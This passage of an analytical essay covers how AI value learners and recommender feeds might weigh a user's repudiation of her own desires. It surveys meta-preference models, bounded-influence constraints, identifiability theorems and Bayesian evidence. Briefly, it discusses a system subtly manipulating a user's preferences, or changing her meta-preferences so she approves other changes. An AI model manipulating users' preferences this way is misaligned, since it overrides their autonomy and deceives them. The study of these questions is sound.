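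Suppose the woman's desire to watch videos has weight 5 and her repudiation of it has weight 3. The desire keeps a weight of 5 − 3 = 2. If the repudiation has weight 6, the desire gets no weight. Only the weights matter, so her repudiation doesn't have to exceed all the pleasure she would get from a hundred clips.

If her desire to watch videos keeps a weight of 2, its effect on her evening depends on the alternatives. If reading a novel has weight 3, a feed that follows the result would steer her towards the novel. If she is too tired to read and the novel's weight drops to 1, the feed would show her the videos. Once the weight of the desire to watch videos is zero, her tiredness makes no difference, because that desire gives the feed no reason to show her a video.

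These two results resemble Watson's two men who give up sex, one of whom regrets the loss while the other sees no loss. But Watson distinguished them by what they judge worthwhile, whereas in Armstrong's model they differ only in the weights of the desire and the repudiation. If the man who thinks his desires are the devil's work has a desire of weight 9 and a repudiation of weight 6, his desire keeps a weight of 3, although he sees no reason to act on it. A defender of the decisive view would call that a mistake. The subtraction suits people who reject a desire only in part. Armstrong mentions that people don't want to be too frightened to get on an amusement park ride, but would be disappointed if it felt perfectly safe.

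He was also unsure whether the weight of every repudiated preference should be allowed to fall to zero. Some preferences concern the kind of person one is, and he thought these might deserve protection even from the person who has them. A woman who has left her church may wish she didn't still long for its music, but a system that removed the longing entirely might remove something she would recognise as part of herself.

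### Discounting unsteady answers

The weight the robot gives a preference varies with the wording of the question, so Armstrong records the average weight and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary. He then supposes that the robot has a meta-preference that the procedure should subtract each preference's standard deviation from its average weight before combining the preferences. Preferences with more variable answers then count for less.

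Suppose the woman rates her desire for the videos at 4.5 in half of her answers and 5.5 in the other half, for an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Her answers about the repudiation vary more, with half at 1 and half at 5, for an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Deducting each standard deviation from its average gives the desire a weight of 4.5 and the repudiation a weight of 1. Subtracting the repudiation leaves the desire with 3.5, which is more than the novel's 3, so the feed goes back to showing her videos. Applying the deduction to the repudiation extends Armstrong's model, because he gives standard deviations only for the robot's ordinary preferences.

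The subtraction is about authority. The deduction is about reliability, and it adds a little of the noise view to the model.

The standard deviation is a crude measure of reliability, however. If the feed asked the woman the same question three hundred times, its estimate of her average answer would be almost exact, but the standard deviation would still be about 2 and the feed would still subtract it. Her answers may also vary for a good reason. She might say 5 on work nights and 1 on Saturdays because she objects to watching only when she has to get up early. Subtracting a standard deviation from a single average would then give the wrong result on both, because the feed should use a repudiation of 5 on work nights, which removes the desire, and 1 on Saturdays, which leaves it at 4.

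### Who sets the weights

Subtracting a repudiation from a desire makes sense only if both are on the same scale. The woman can probably say whether she would rather watch a video or read, but she would find it harder to say how many units to subtract for her regret. If the learner doubled its scale for repudiations, her 3 would become a 6 and cancel her desire, even though she hadn't changed. A comment beneath *Full toy model for preference learning* raises the related problem that people have trouble using a scale consistently when its values differ greatly, and may not realize it.

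In the toy model, the robot has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and a blue egg anywhere else. The procedure fills in this missing comparison by giving both categories the same average value, so it assigns some positions on the belt a positive value, which Armstrong admits makes no sense.

Designers also set some of the weights. In the toy model, the ordinary procedure has its own default weight, which determines how much the robot's wish to deduct standard deviations changes the result. If the two procedures counted equally for the woman, her desire might end up at 2.75, halfway between 2 and 3.5, and the novel would win again because of a setting unrelated to her.

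When a critic objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to those people's ordinary preferences. That may be sensible, but it means someone other than the user decides which repudiations are terrible. His procedure does give users some say, because a user's belief that higher-order preferences should count for more is itself a meta-preference that can be weighed. A follower of Frankfurt might then have her higher-order preferences treated as nearly decisive, while her neighbour would not.

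Even the weight of the desire may depend on the system. In the framework that Franklin and colleagues propose, preferences and behaviour shape each other, and the surroundings influence both. If the woman's desire has weight 5 partly because the feed has shown her videos every night for a year, a weight meant to describe her partly reflects the feed's own influence.

Armstrong accepts that such a procedure constructs a person's values instead of discovering them. He doesn't believe that a person already has a uniquely correct utility function, and he concedes that his method rests on some arbitrary choices. He aims for an adequate result and hopes that any reasonable set of choices will avoid disasters. Different choices are more likely to give the same result on disasters than on how the woman spends her evenings. Nearly any set of weights will include her strong preference that nobody kill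 everyone, but whether she sees videos tonight depends on whether the procedure arrives at 2 or 3.5.

Armstrong also expected that if an AI system told someone what she really prefers, she would almost inevitably disagree, partly because she would resent having the answer imposed on her. He suggested involving her in constructing the answer. He also suggested that the system might subtly manipulate her preferences towards the result if its designers were confident that the result was safe, though few people who objected to the answer would be happier with being manipulated into accepting it.

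An older proposal avoids weights by appealing to an improved version of the person. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, proposed that AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The last condition builds second-order desires into the definition. But the woman's feed has no access to this improved version of her, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find it far from clear how to put such an abstract principle into practice. Armstrong mostly excludes preferences that a person would form only in very unusual circumstances, arguing that the right circumstances can get people to endorse almost anything.

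### When meta-preferences oppose each other

Armstrong's procedure has to apply meta-preferences in some order, so he ranks them and lets each refer only to those below it. People's attitudes don't always fit such an order. Suppose the woman thinks she should be stricter with herself, with weight 4, and also that she should be easier on herself, with weight 3. Her strict side regards the wish for leniency as an excuse, and her lenient side regards the strictness as a bad habit.

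If the learner applies the strict preference first, the lenient one's weight falls from 3 to 0 and the strict one's stays at 4. If it applies the lenient preference first, the strict one's weight falls from 4 to 1, so the strict preference can then lower the lenient one's only from 3 to 2. The order therefore determines whether she is strict or lenient on balance, which could in turn strengthen or weaken her repudiation of the videos.

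A preference can also refer to itself. Wanting a simple moral system is a simple preference, so it could reinforce itself, and a wish to penalise all simple meta-preferences would penalise itself. Armstrong thought tools from logic could probably handle outright paradoxes, but he left self-referential preferences as an open problem.

### Guilty pleasures

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin describe a person's attitudes to her own tastes more simply in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They distinguish whether she likes something from whether she likes that fact about herself:

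| | **She likes the thing** | **She dislikes the thing** |
|---|---|---|
| **She likes that about herself** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| **She dislikes that about herself** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Someone has a guilty pleasure if she enjoys a film and wishes she didn't, and a guilty hatred if she dislikes exercise and dislikes that about herself. As the table shows, people disown their aversions too, so a learner that looked only for unwanted cravings would miss a person who wishes she liked running.

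A person can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it. Ashton and Franklin treat preferences about one's future preferences separately. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them in future, because he feels he is missing out. The woman may be embarrassed by her videos but not want to stop enjoying them. A feed that placed her in the "guilty pleasure" cell would have some information about how she feels, but it would still need to ask whether she wants to change before trying to wean her off the clips.

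Ashton and Franklin also claim that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, which would be a reason to trust them. They cite a 2019 book by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew and offer an example but no data. Passing a fast-food restaurant, they say, may change what a person wants to eat now without changing her preference for being healthy, though a chronic illness might change that. But this comparison is between a specific want and a general aim, and general aims may be steadier whether or not they are about one's desires. A first-order desire to live near the sea, for example, can last for decades. Repeated surveys are a better test of whether repudiations are stable.

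Ashton and Franklin are mainly interested in how recommendation systems change people. Some earlier proposals penalised a system for shifting a user's preferences away from what they would have become under random recommendations, or removed its incentive to shift them at all. Ashton and Franklin object that some users welcome such a shift. A man who comes to love opera through his feed may be grateful, and only his meta-preferences distinguish his case from manipulation. They propose that a system which can predict an item's effect on a user should ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. The system could also show users its estimate of their tastes. If a user has watched several 1970s musicals but says they don't reflect her taste, the system can treat them as an anomaly.

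They admit that this would not end manipulation. A system that had to respect a user's meta-preferences might try to change those first, so that she would then approve of any change to her other preferences. They don't know how easy this would be.

### Limits on a system's influence

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran deal with this worry in *Constructive Alignment* by limiting how a system may affect people's preferences. In their model, a person's preferences come in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to values. At each step, the system's action and interface design affect the world, the person's beliefs and every layer of her preferences. The system tries to improve her estimated well-being, but it may only use strategies that satisfy certain constraints.

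Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, but they use the word differently from Armstrong, whose learner looks for meta-preferences in the person. They choose theirs in advance, and they say other choices would be possible. The woman's wish not to want the videos is therefore not one of the constraints, although it may affect whether the feed meets them.

One constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back at the end of some period. Her repudiation today matters here as a prediction of what she will think later. But a feed could satisfy this constraint by persuading her over several months that scrolling is harmless. Inner coherence, which limits the conflict between her layers of preference, has a similar weakness, because a feed could reduce that conflict by weakening either her desire or her objection to it.

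The bounded influence constraint should prevent this. It compares her preferences under the feed with what they would have been under some baseline policy. Let Δ*ₜ* be the distance between the two at time *t*. The feed must keep Δ*ₜ* below a fixed limit at every step and the sum of all the Δ*ₜ* within a budget *B*.

Suppose the woman would choose a video over a novel 60% of the time under a neutral feed. A feed that promotes videos raises this to 70% in the first week and 80% in the second, so the distances are 0.1 and 0.2. If the limit is 0.15, the feed exceeds it in the second week.

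Now suppose she asks the feed to help her lose interest, and it lowers the figure to 50%, where it stays. The distance is 0.1 every week after that. A budget of 1 runs out after ten weeks, even though her taste changed only once and she asked for the change. As the formula stands, a lasting change uses more of the budget than a passing one, and a welcome change uses as much as an unwelcome one. Ashton and Franklin found this same fault in earlier proposals.

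Kanwal and Tran recognise part of the problem. They say that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when a person's existing path involves harm, such as addiction. A designer could choose a different baseline, such as the help a good counsellor would give. The woman's request might then stay within the budget, but only because the designer had already decided that her repudiation deserved help.

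Two further constraints are easier to apply to her. Epistemic integrity requires the feed not to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences. If she rejects the videos because she wrongly thinks they are damaging her memory, the feed may correct her, but it may not encourage the mistake. It also may not tell her that lost sleep is harmless. Kanwal and Tran restrict this constraint to matters of fact, so the feed could not use it to argue her out of thinking that her evenings lack seriousness. The last constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, requires the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants, which is another reason for the feed to offer her a bedtime switch.

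A value learner could avoid choosing which preferences count by requiring all of them to agree. Kanwal and Tran discuss a criterion of this kind, from Micah Carroll and his co-authors, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person might have. Inaction always passes this test, so in practice a system that followed the criterion would often do nothing.

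### Replacing preferences with values

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that the problem starts with representing people by preference orderings. An ordering can record that the woman ranks videos above novels, but not why, so a craving, a fad and a serious commitment all look alike. They accept that meta-preferences are an improvement, but point out that someone still has to decide which circumstances distort a choice and what full information would include, because the orderings don't specify either. Armstrong's difficulty with weights fits this criticism, since he had to decide by other means which meta-preferences deserved less weight.

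Edelman and colleagues object to writing the woman's sentence into a language-model assistant's instructions, which might seem an easier solution. They argue that plain text doesn't specify how one principle bears on another. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could mean giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas without the answers. "Help me not to want videos" is just as ambiguous when the woman asks for a video at ten o'clock. They add that after a long conversation, it is hard to distinguish what a user wanted from what the system suggested and the user accepted.

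They propose "thick models of value", which include an account of what a value is. In one version, values are the criteria people attend to when they choose, provided those criteria matter to them for more than their usefulness. An assistant working for someone who wants to live healthily would ask what they care about, and might find that vitality and enjoying physical activity matter more to them than a long life. With the woman who scrolls in the evening, the assistant would try to find out what makes an evening good. She might say she likes having something to laugh about with her sister. Sending her sister four clips would serve that value, but the remaining two hours of scrolling would not.

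This gives the feed more information than a desire of 5 and a repudiation of 3, but it doesn't show that the feed should disregard the desire to scroll. Edelman and colleagues want their models to separate values from tastes and addictions, but people enjoy many things that express no value, and a hedonist would say that the pleasure counts anyway. Designing a system to serve only values means rejecting the hedonist's view.

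The method behind this account of values, Moral Graph Elicitation, is the only proposal described here that researchers have tested on people. Participants talk to a language model about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview is designed to elicit more than slogans. Some participants who began by quoting the Bible later said that she should be able to consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combine these judgments into a graph. According to Edelman and colleagues, 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

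That result is encouraging for a method of making collective decisions, but it is weaker evidence about repudiation, because a person can think a procedure is fair even if it hasn't identified what would make her better off. Nobody compared users whose feeds followed their elicited values with users whose feeds followed their clicks. Oliver Klingefjord led the work on the method and co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, so the report of the result is not independent. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical". *Constructive Alignment* criticises it for describing what a coherent system would look like without providing a mechanism to produce one, but leaves its own distance measures, limits and baseline unspecified.

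Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had earlier proposed that an AI system helping one person over a long time should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than match that person's preferences. Preferences change, and not always because people learn something. If the woman gradually comes to like her videos without reservation, her later preferences needn't be better informed than her earlier ones. A system could combine the preferences she has at different times, but it would have to decide how much weight to give each. Society would have to work out the standards of a good assistant, and developers could train the system on people's judgments of how such an assistant behaves. The question would then be what an assistant may do for someone who disowns a desire, even when nobody can say what she most deeply wants.

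They suggest that a good assistant recognises that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, but also respects her autonomy. When a choice is hard, it doesn't pretend to know which option is better or try to optimise her life. When the woman opens the app at ten o'clock, her values are a reason to remind her of what she said in the morning, and her autonomy is a reason to play the video if she still wants it.

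## Treating a repudiation as an observation: the probability model

Most of these proposals need to estimate whether the woman really rejects her videos. They can treat her sentence as an observation, like a thermometer reading, and calculate how much it should change the probability that she would be better off without the videos. The calculation is short, but it depends on how likely she would be to say the same thing if she were content with her evenings, which can't be learned by watching her more closely.

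### Why her behaviour fits every explanation

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores what she does in each situation by how much she wants it, and the planner turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. The learner sees only her policy, meaning what she does in every situation, and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it. The paper assumes that the learner already knows the policy perfectly, so more observation could not help.

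Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour. The one-line proof is that, whatever the person does, some possible planner ignores her wants and does exactly that. The woman might love the videos, hate them or care only about stamp collecting, and in each case some planner would have her watching for two hours a night. If the learner picks a reward function anyway and acts on it, the results could be very bad, because for any policy it adopts, some reward function makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

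Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether simplicity helps here. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any explanation of the woman must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

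- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and is perfectly anti-rational.

A realistic explanation, such as that she values sleep and finds it hard to stop watching, needs more information because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many such details. The two argue informally that realistic explanations need this extra information, and they call the claim a conjecture. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic explanation is very short.

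Even if a learner ruled out the absurd explanations, it could still reverse every want in the realistic explanation and also reverse how the planner responds to wants. The two changes cancel, so the predicted behaviour stays the same. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, but it implies that the feed should keep her awake.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a less strange example of opposite wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand and calls his bet. Her call fits two explanations. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably winning. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. An observer who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which explanation is right, but only if he knew what each step referred to.

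The theorem still applies when the planner's record includes what the woman says, because speech is also behavior. A planner that produces "I wish I didn't want this" whatever she wants fits her statement as well as a sincere one does. Her statement becomes evidence only if the designer assumes that people who reject a desire are more likely to say so than people who don't. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They point out that people constantly judge what others want, and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. The assumption about sincerity is very reasonable, but the designer has to supply it.

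The designer also can't avoid the choice by asking the woman how rational she is. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. If a learner adopted her assessment, its model of her would depend partly on how people had questioned her.

Later work adds restrictions to get an answer. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a related result, that a passive observer cannot distinguish a biased user of an AI system in one environment from an unbiased user in a rescaled one. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choices identify rewards exactly if the observer already knows a pattern of behaviour whose expected reward is zero in every situation. To meet this condition for the woman, a designer would need to know in advance some way of spending an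 evening that was worth exactly nothing to her.

### Inferring preferences from inconsistent people

Researchers had begun to build in such assumptions before Armstrong and Mindermann proved them necessary. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) starts from someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. The smoking, like the woman's late nights, is too regular to be random error.

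They assume instead that people discount the future hyperbolically. A reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value, so $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, and a person takes $100 now instead. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. On the thirtieth day, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

In their main example, people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice heads for a vegetarian café, but comes to a donut shop on the way and goes in. She is naive, meaning she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The learner considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error, and calculates how probable each is given the route. Someone who simply preferred donuts would have had no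 reason to take Beth's detour.

This lets the learner infer a preference that a simple count of choices would not suggest. Evans and colleagues gave such a learner data on three lunches, two at the donut shop and one at the café after a detour. It inferred a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as an error. If the woman leaves her phone in the kitchen on some nights and watches videos in bed on the others, the same reasoning would give the kitchen nights more weight than their number alone would.

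Evans and colleagues tested these inferences by showing the same lunches to 50 people, of whom 54% thought the person preferred the café. That is weak support, since the 7-point margin of error included an even split. In another experiment, people who knew nothing about the walker's tastes or beliefs wrote their own explanations of a single route. They favoured ordinary preferences and false beliefs, such as not knowing that the nearer donut shop was open, over temptation.

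The inference also doesn't use the smoker's wish to quit. The learner observes only where people walk, and assumes their preferences are what they would choose without discounting. That is a normative assumption about which of a person's conflicting choices reflect their preferences, and someone who thinks immediate pleasure should count in full would reject it.

Even a learner that knows exactly how a person discounts may be unable to tell what is best for her. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising the next day gives −16, and the benefit on the day after that is 30. When she is deciding whether to join, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she should join. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 +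 30/2 = −1, so she doesn't exercise.

A naive person therefore pays for a membership she doesn't use. A sophisticated one foresees this and never joins, so she looks just like someone who doesn't care about fitness. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in almost any environment. A hyperbolic discounter's behaviour fits several reward functions that imply different best actions under steadier discounting, and even infinite data on her behaviour would not show which is right. If the woman who never joined says she wishes she were the kind of person who would go, her words could distinguish her from someone who doesn't care, as long as the learner has some reason to believe them.

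Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) relax another assumption about people in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, which considers someone who is still learning to act well. They prove that a value learner can recover this person's preferences in some settings, but that no method is guaranteed to do so in others.

### Words and acts as noisy choices

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the same calculation to statements and behaviour. It treats everything a person does to guide a robot as a choice from a set of options, whether she demonstrates a task, pushes the robot's arm, switches it off or tells it to avoid the rug. For each kind of signal, the designer specifies the options she had and the robot behaviour each one corresponds to. The learner then assumes that she tends to pick the option that leads to better robot behaviour.

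The formula for "tends to" gives each option *c* a probability proportional to exp(*β* × *r*(*c*)), where *r*(*c*) is the reward from the behaviour that *c* corresponds to and *β* measures how reliably the person chooses well. Suppose the woman can either ask the feed to keep the videos or tell it that she wishes she didn't want them, and that the second option corresponds to an evening without videos. If the reward from that evening is 1.4 higher than from an evening with videos and *β* is 1, she is about four times as likely to repudiate her desire for the videos as to ask for them, since exp(1.4) is about 4. She therefore repudiates it with a probability of about 0.8.

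If an evening without videos is worth less to her, the formula puts that probability below one half however careless she is, reaching one half only if she chooses at random. The formula therefore can't describe a woman who enjoys the videos but usually disowns them, out of shame or to please her sister. It counts only the rewards from what the machine will do, but she may be speaking for her sister to hear. A designer who expects stigma has to add the sister's approval to the reward for disowning the videos.

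Jeon and colleagues also suggest that a person's choice of signal is informative. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have corrected it probably thought its whole plan was bad. Similarly, if the app has a one-tap lock that the woman never uses, her complaint about the videos may be weaker evidence than it would be if the app had no lock.

Several later papers extend this approach. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses it to describe six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down a reward function more than demonstrations can, because a demonstration shows only that one course of action beats others from the same starting point. In the woman's case, her viewing compares only evenings that begin with the craving,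 whereas the learner can ask her to compare one of them with an evening on which the craving never came. However, the proof treats each comparison as a firm constraint on her reward function, so it doesn't cover answers that shame has distorted.

Economists have another way to combine what people say with what they do. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the same hidden traits influence a person's statements and her choices, not that the statements are accurate. A job-seeker who says she has a 90% chance of accepting any job differs from one who says 90% for a high wage and 10% for a low one, even if both exaggerate. The economist sorts job-seekers into types by their answers, then looks at what people of each type actually do.

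Méango and colleagues applied this to American survey data on health and work. Based on people's stated expectations, poor health would raise their chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect estimated from their later choices was smaller, and the combined estimate was close to the one from choices alone. The method could help a feed predict how much the woman would watch if it stopped autoplaying clips. But it estimates what people do, so it can't be used to determine whether she would be better off.

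*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes nearer to measuring how a person's experience turns out. The film site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen, and 551 of these guesses could be compared with a later rating. The guesses correlated with the ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained. Adding the guesses to all the data the recommenders used cut the prediction error by 26%. People evidently know something about their own tastes that their past behaviour doesn't reveal.

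People seem to know less about their reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help with a message, but urgency had almost no relation to their choices. The effort of writing the message predicted those choices best. A learner might therefore believe the woman about how much she will enjoy a clip, but be more careful when she says the clips are ruining her concentration.

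Neither experiment measured repudiation. A user may rate a guilty pleasure highly, so a learner's predictions of her ratings, even if perfect, would not show whether she wished she liked something else.

If a feed doesn't take account of what users say, a user can express her reflective view only through her behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose reflective part decides whether to start watching and whose impulsive part determines how long she watches. If clips hold her attention four times as long as documentaries do, she has to turn down more than three-quarters of the clips before the feed gains more by offering documentaries. A user who struggles to resist clips will have trouble turning down enough of them to signal her reflective view.

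### One repudiation and two explanations

The simplest version of the calculation compares two hypotheses about the woman. Under H1, she would be better off if the feed did not serve her desire for the videos. Under H2, she values the viewing and feels guilty about it. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose the learner starts with no reason to favour either, so each has a probability of 0.5. It assumes that she would repudiate the videos with probability 0.8 if H1 is true and 0.3 if H2 is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of H1 after one repudiation is

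(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

With even starting probabilities, only the ratio of 0.8 to 0.3 matters. This is the likelihood ratio, and here it is about 2.7.

| What the learner observes | Probability under H1 | Probability under H2 | Probability of H1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repudiation | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| One repudiation where stigma is strong | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
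| Five independent repudiations | 0.33 | 0.002 | 0.99 |
| Five repudiations from one lasting guilt | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| Silence when asked | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.22 |

Stigma weakens the evidence without making anyone's guilt less sincere. If her friends and newspapers all treat phone use as a vice, she is more likely to disown her videos even if she values them. If the second probability rises to 0.6 as a result, her repudiation hardly separates the two hypotheses. At 0.8, equal to the first, it would give the learner no evidence either way. The noise view, read as a claim about reliability, holds that many real repudiations are nearly this uninformative.

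The starting probabilities matter as much as stigma does. If the designer initially thought that only a third of women with this viewing history fitted H1, the original figures of 0.8 and 0.3 would also give H1 a probability of 0.57.

Some evidence suggests that regret is more common when people watch against their own intentions, which would support a higher figure under H1 than under H2. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots in which regret was highest when people departed from the goal that had made them pick up the phone. People did this in about 60% of sessions. But people also drift into activities they value, and the analysis doesn't show how often they regret doing so, so it can't provide the figure under H2.

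A designer could instead choose one signal and treat its reliability as known. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) proposes this for recommendation systems. An item's value to a user is a hidden variable. The designer picks an "anchor", such as a user's report of an unwanted post, and assumes a probability that the item is valuable given that signal. The system then infers what clicks and shares imply about value. According to the paper, the choice of anchor helps to give "value" its meaning. A system anchored on repudiations would learn to detect repudiated videos, while one anchored on likes would produce a different feed from the same data, though both designers would call the result "value".

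### Counting the same guilt five times

Suppose the woman says the same thing on five evenings. Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct if the signals are independent given what she wants. The likelihood ratio then rises from about 2.7 to about 135, and the probability of H1 rises to 0.99.

Her five statements are unlikely to be independent. Suppose she feels a lasting guilt about her evenings with probability 0.8 under H1 and 0.3 under H2, and that she makes the remark every evening if she feels this guilt and never otherwise. After the first remark, the learner knows that she feels guilty. The other four follow from that under either hypothesis, so the probability of H1 stays at 0.73 however many times she repeats the remark. The same holds if her guilt leads her to speak on only some evenings, as long as it does so equally often under both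 hypotheses.

Repetition does help when some repudiations come from passing moods. Suppose that, of the 0.3 probability of a repudiation under H2, only 0.1 comes from lasting guilt and the rest from moods that arise independently each evening. A woman without lasting guilt is very unlikely to be in such a mood five evenings running, so the probability of five repudiations under H2 falls to about 0.1. If every repudiation under H1 reflects a lasting attitude, the probability of H1 rises to 0.89. Further repetition adds almost nothing, because a woman with lasting guilt would keep repudiating her videos whether or not she values them.

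Answers gathered by different methods can share a cause too. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to divide coins among kinds of content, and later to arrange a feed themselves. Their coin allocations were closer to the feeds they arranged than to a feed designed to maximise engagement, which suggests that they didn't allocate the coins at random. But people complete both tasks deliberately, probably with the same ideals in mind, so a learner shouldn't treat the two results as independent evidence against the engagement feed.

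The same mistake is more dangerous with behaviour, because a feed records so much of it. If women under H1 and H2 are equally likely to watch on a given night, another night's viewing changes nothing. But if the probability of watching is 0.6 under H1 and 0.9 under H2, one night of viewing combined with one repudiation gives H1 a probability of 0.64. If the learner multiplies in thirty nights as though they were independent, that probability falls to about 1 in 70,000, and her repudiation no longer has any practical effect. Yet one habit may explain all thirty nights, just as one feeling of guilt may explain five remarks. A learner that counts the nights separately but treats the remarks as repetition favours H2 without evidence.

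### What silence means

The table's figure for silence applies only if someone asked the woman about her videos and she had a real opportunity to object. She stays silent with probability 0.2 under H1 and 0.7 under H2, so her silence lowers the probability of H1 to 0.22.

On real platforms, most users who stay silent do so for reasons unrelated to what they would answer. Chen and colleagues report that MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts on their homepage. Suppose the woman answers such prompts only 1.2% of the time, whatever she feels. The probability that she repudiates the videos is then 0.012 × 0.8 under H1 and 0.012 × 0.3 under H2, so silence is almost certain under both. After silence, the probability of H1 is 0.498, barely below the initial 0.5. If she does answer and repudiates them, it still rises to 0.73, because the 0.012 cancels.

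Feedback buttons show a similar pattern. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) finds that over 95% of users report fewer than 1% of the videos they watch. About 8% of users report a video on a later viewing after not reporting it the first time. The paper suggests that they may have skipped it at first, or found reporting too much trouble. A feed that treated every unreported video as approved would therefore record many false approvals.

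### When the feed should act

The decision depends on the value the designer assigns to each outcome as well as on the probability. Suppose that curbing the videos makes the woman better off by 4 units if H1 is true and worse off by 6 if H2 is true, because she would lose something she values. If *p* is the probability of H1, the expected gain is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.6.

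A probability of 0.73 after one repudiation is therefore enough for the feed to act, with an expected gain of about 1.3. Where stigma is strong, the probability is only 0.57, which is not enough, so the feed should leave the videos alone. In that case, treating five statements as independent would raise the probability from 0.57 to 0.81, and the feed would act. If one lasting shame produced all five statements, the feed would act when it shouldn't, because the probability should have stayed at 0.57.

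Gentler measures need less evidence. A bedtime switch might gain her 2 under H1 and lose her 0.2 under H2. It is worth offering whenever the probability of H1 is above 0.09, as it is even after an informative silence. A designer who asks only whether to "believe" the repudiation will miss this, because the same belief can justify the switch but not the curb.

It may also be better to ask another question first. Suppose the learner gives H1 a probability of 0.57 and asks the woman whether she would still mind the videos if she had slept well. She says yes with probability 0.7 under H1 and 0.2 under H2. A yes raises the probability of H1 to 0.82, which justifies curbing the videos, and a no lowers it to 0.33. The expected gain from asking is about 1.1, compared with zero from leaving the feed as it is, so the question is worth asking if it annoys her by less than 1.1. Jeon and colleagues suggest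 choosing the kind of feedback from which the learner expects to learn most, with an allowance for the user's time. A designer also has to check that at least one answer would change what the feed does.

These gains and losses are on a common scale, so someone has to decide how a dull evening compares with a lost hour of sleep. Armstrong had the same difficulty with his weights.

### The decisive view as probability and as authority

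If the decisive view is a claim about reliability, it means that a woman who values her videos almost never repudiates them after reflection. If the probability of a repudiation under H2 is 0.001 instead of 0.3, the likelihood ratio is 800, and one repudiation raises the probability of H1 from 0.5 to 0.999. The learner becomes almost certain of H1 unless it was already almost certain of H2. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, this corresponds to the limit as *β* goes to infinity. The person then never chooses a worse option, so each statement rules out every reward function under which saying something else would have been better.

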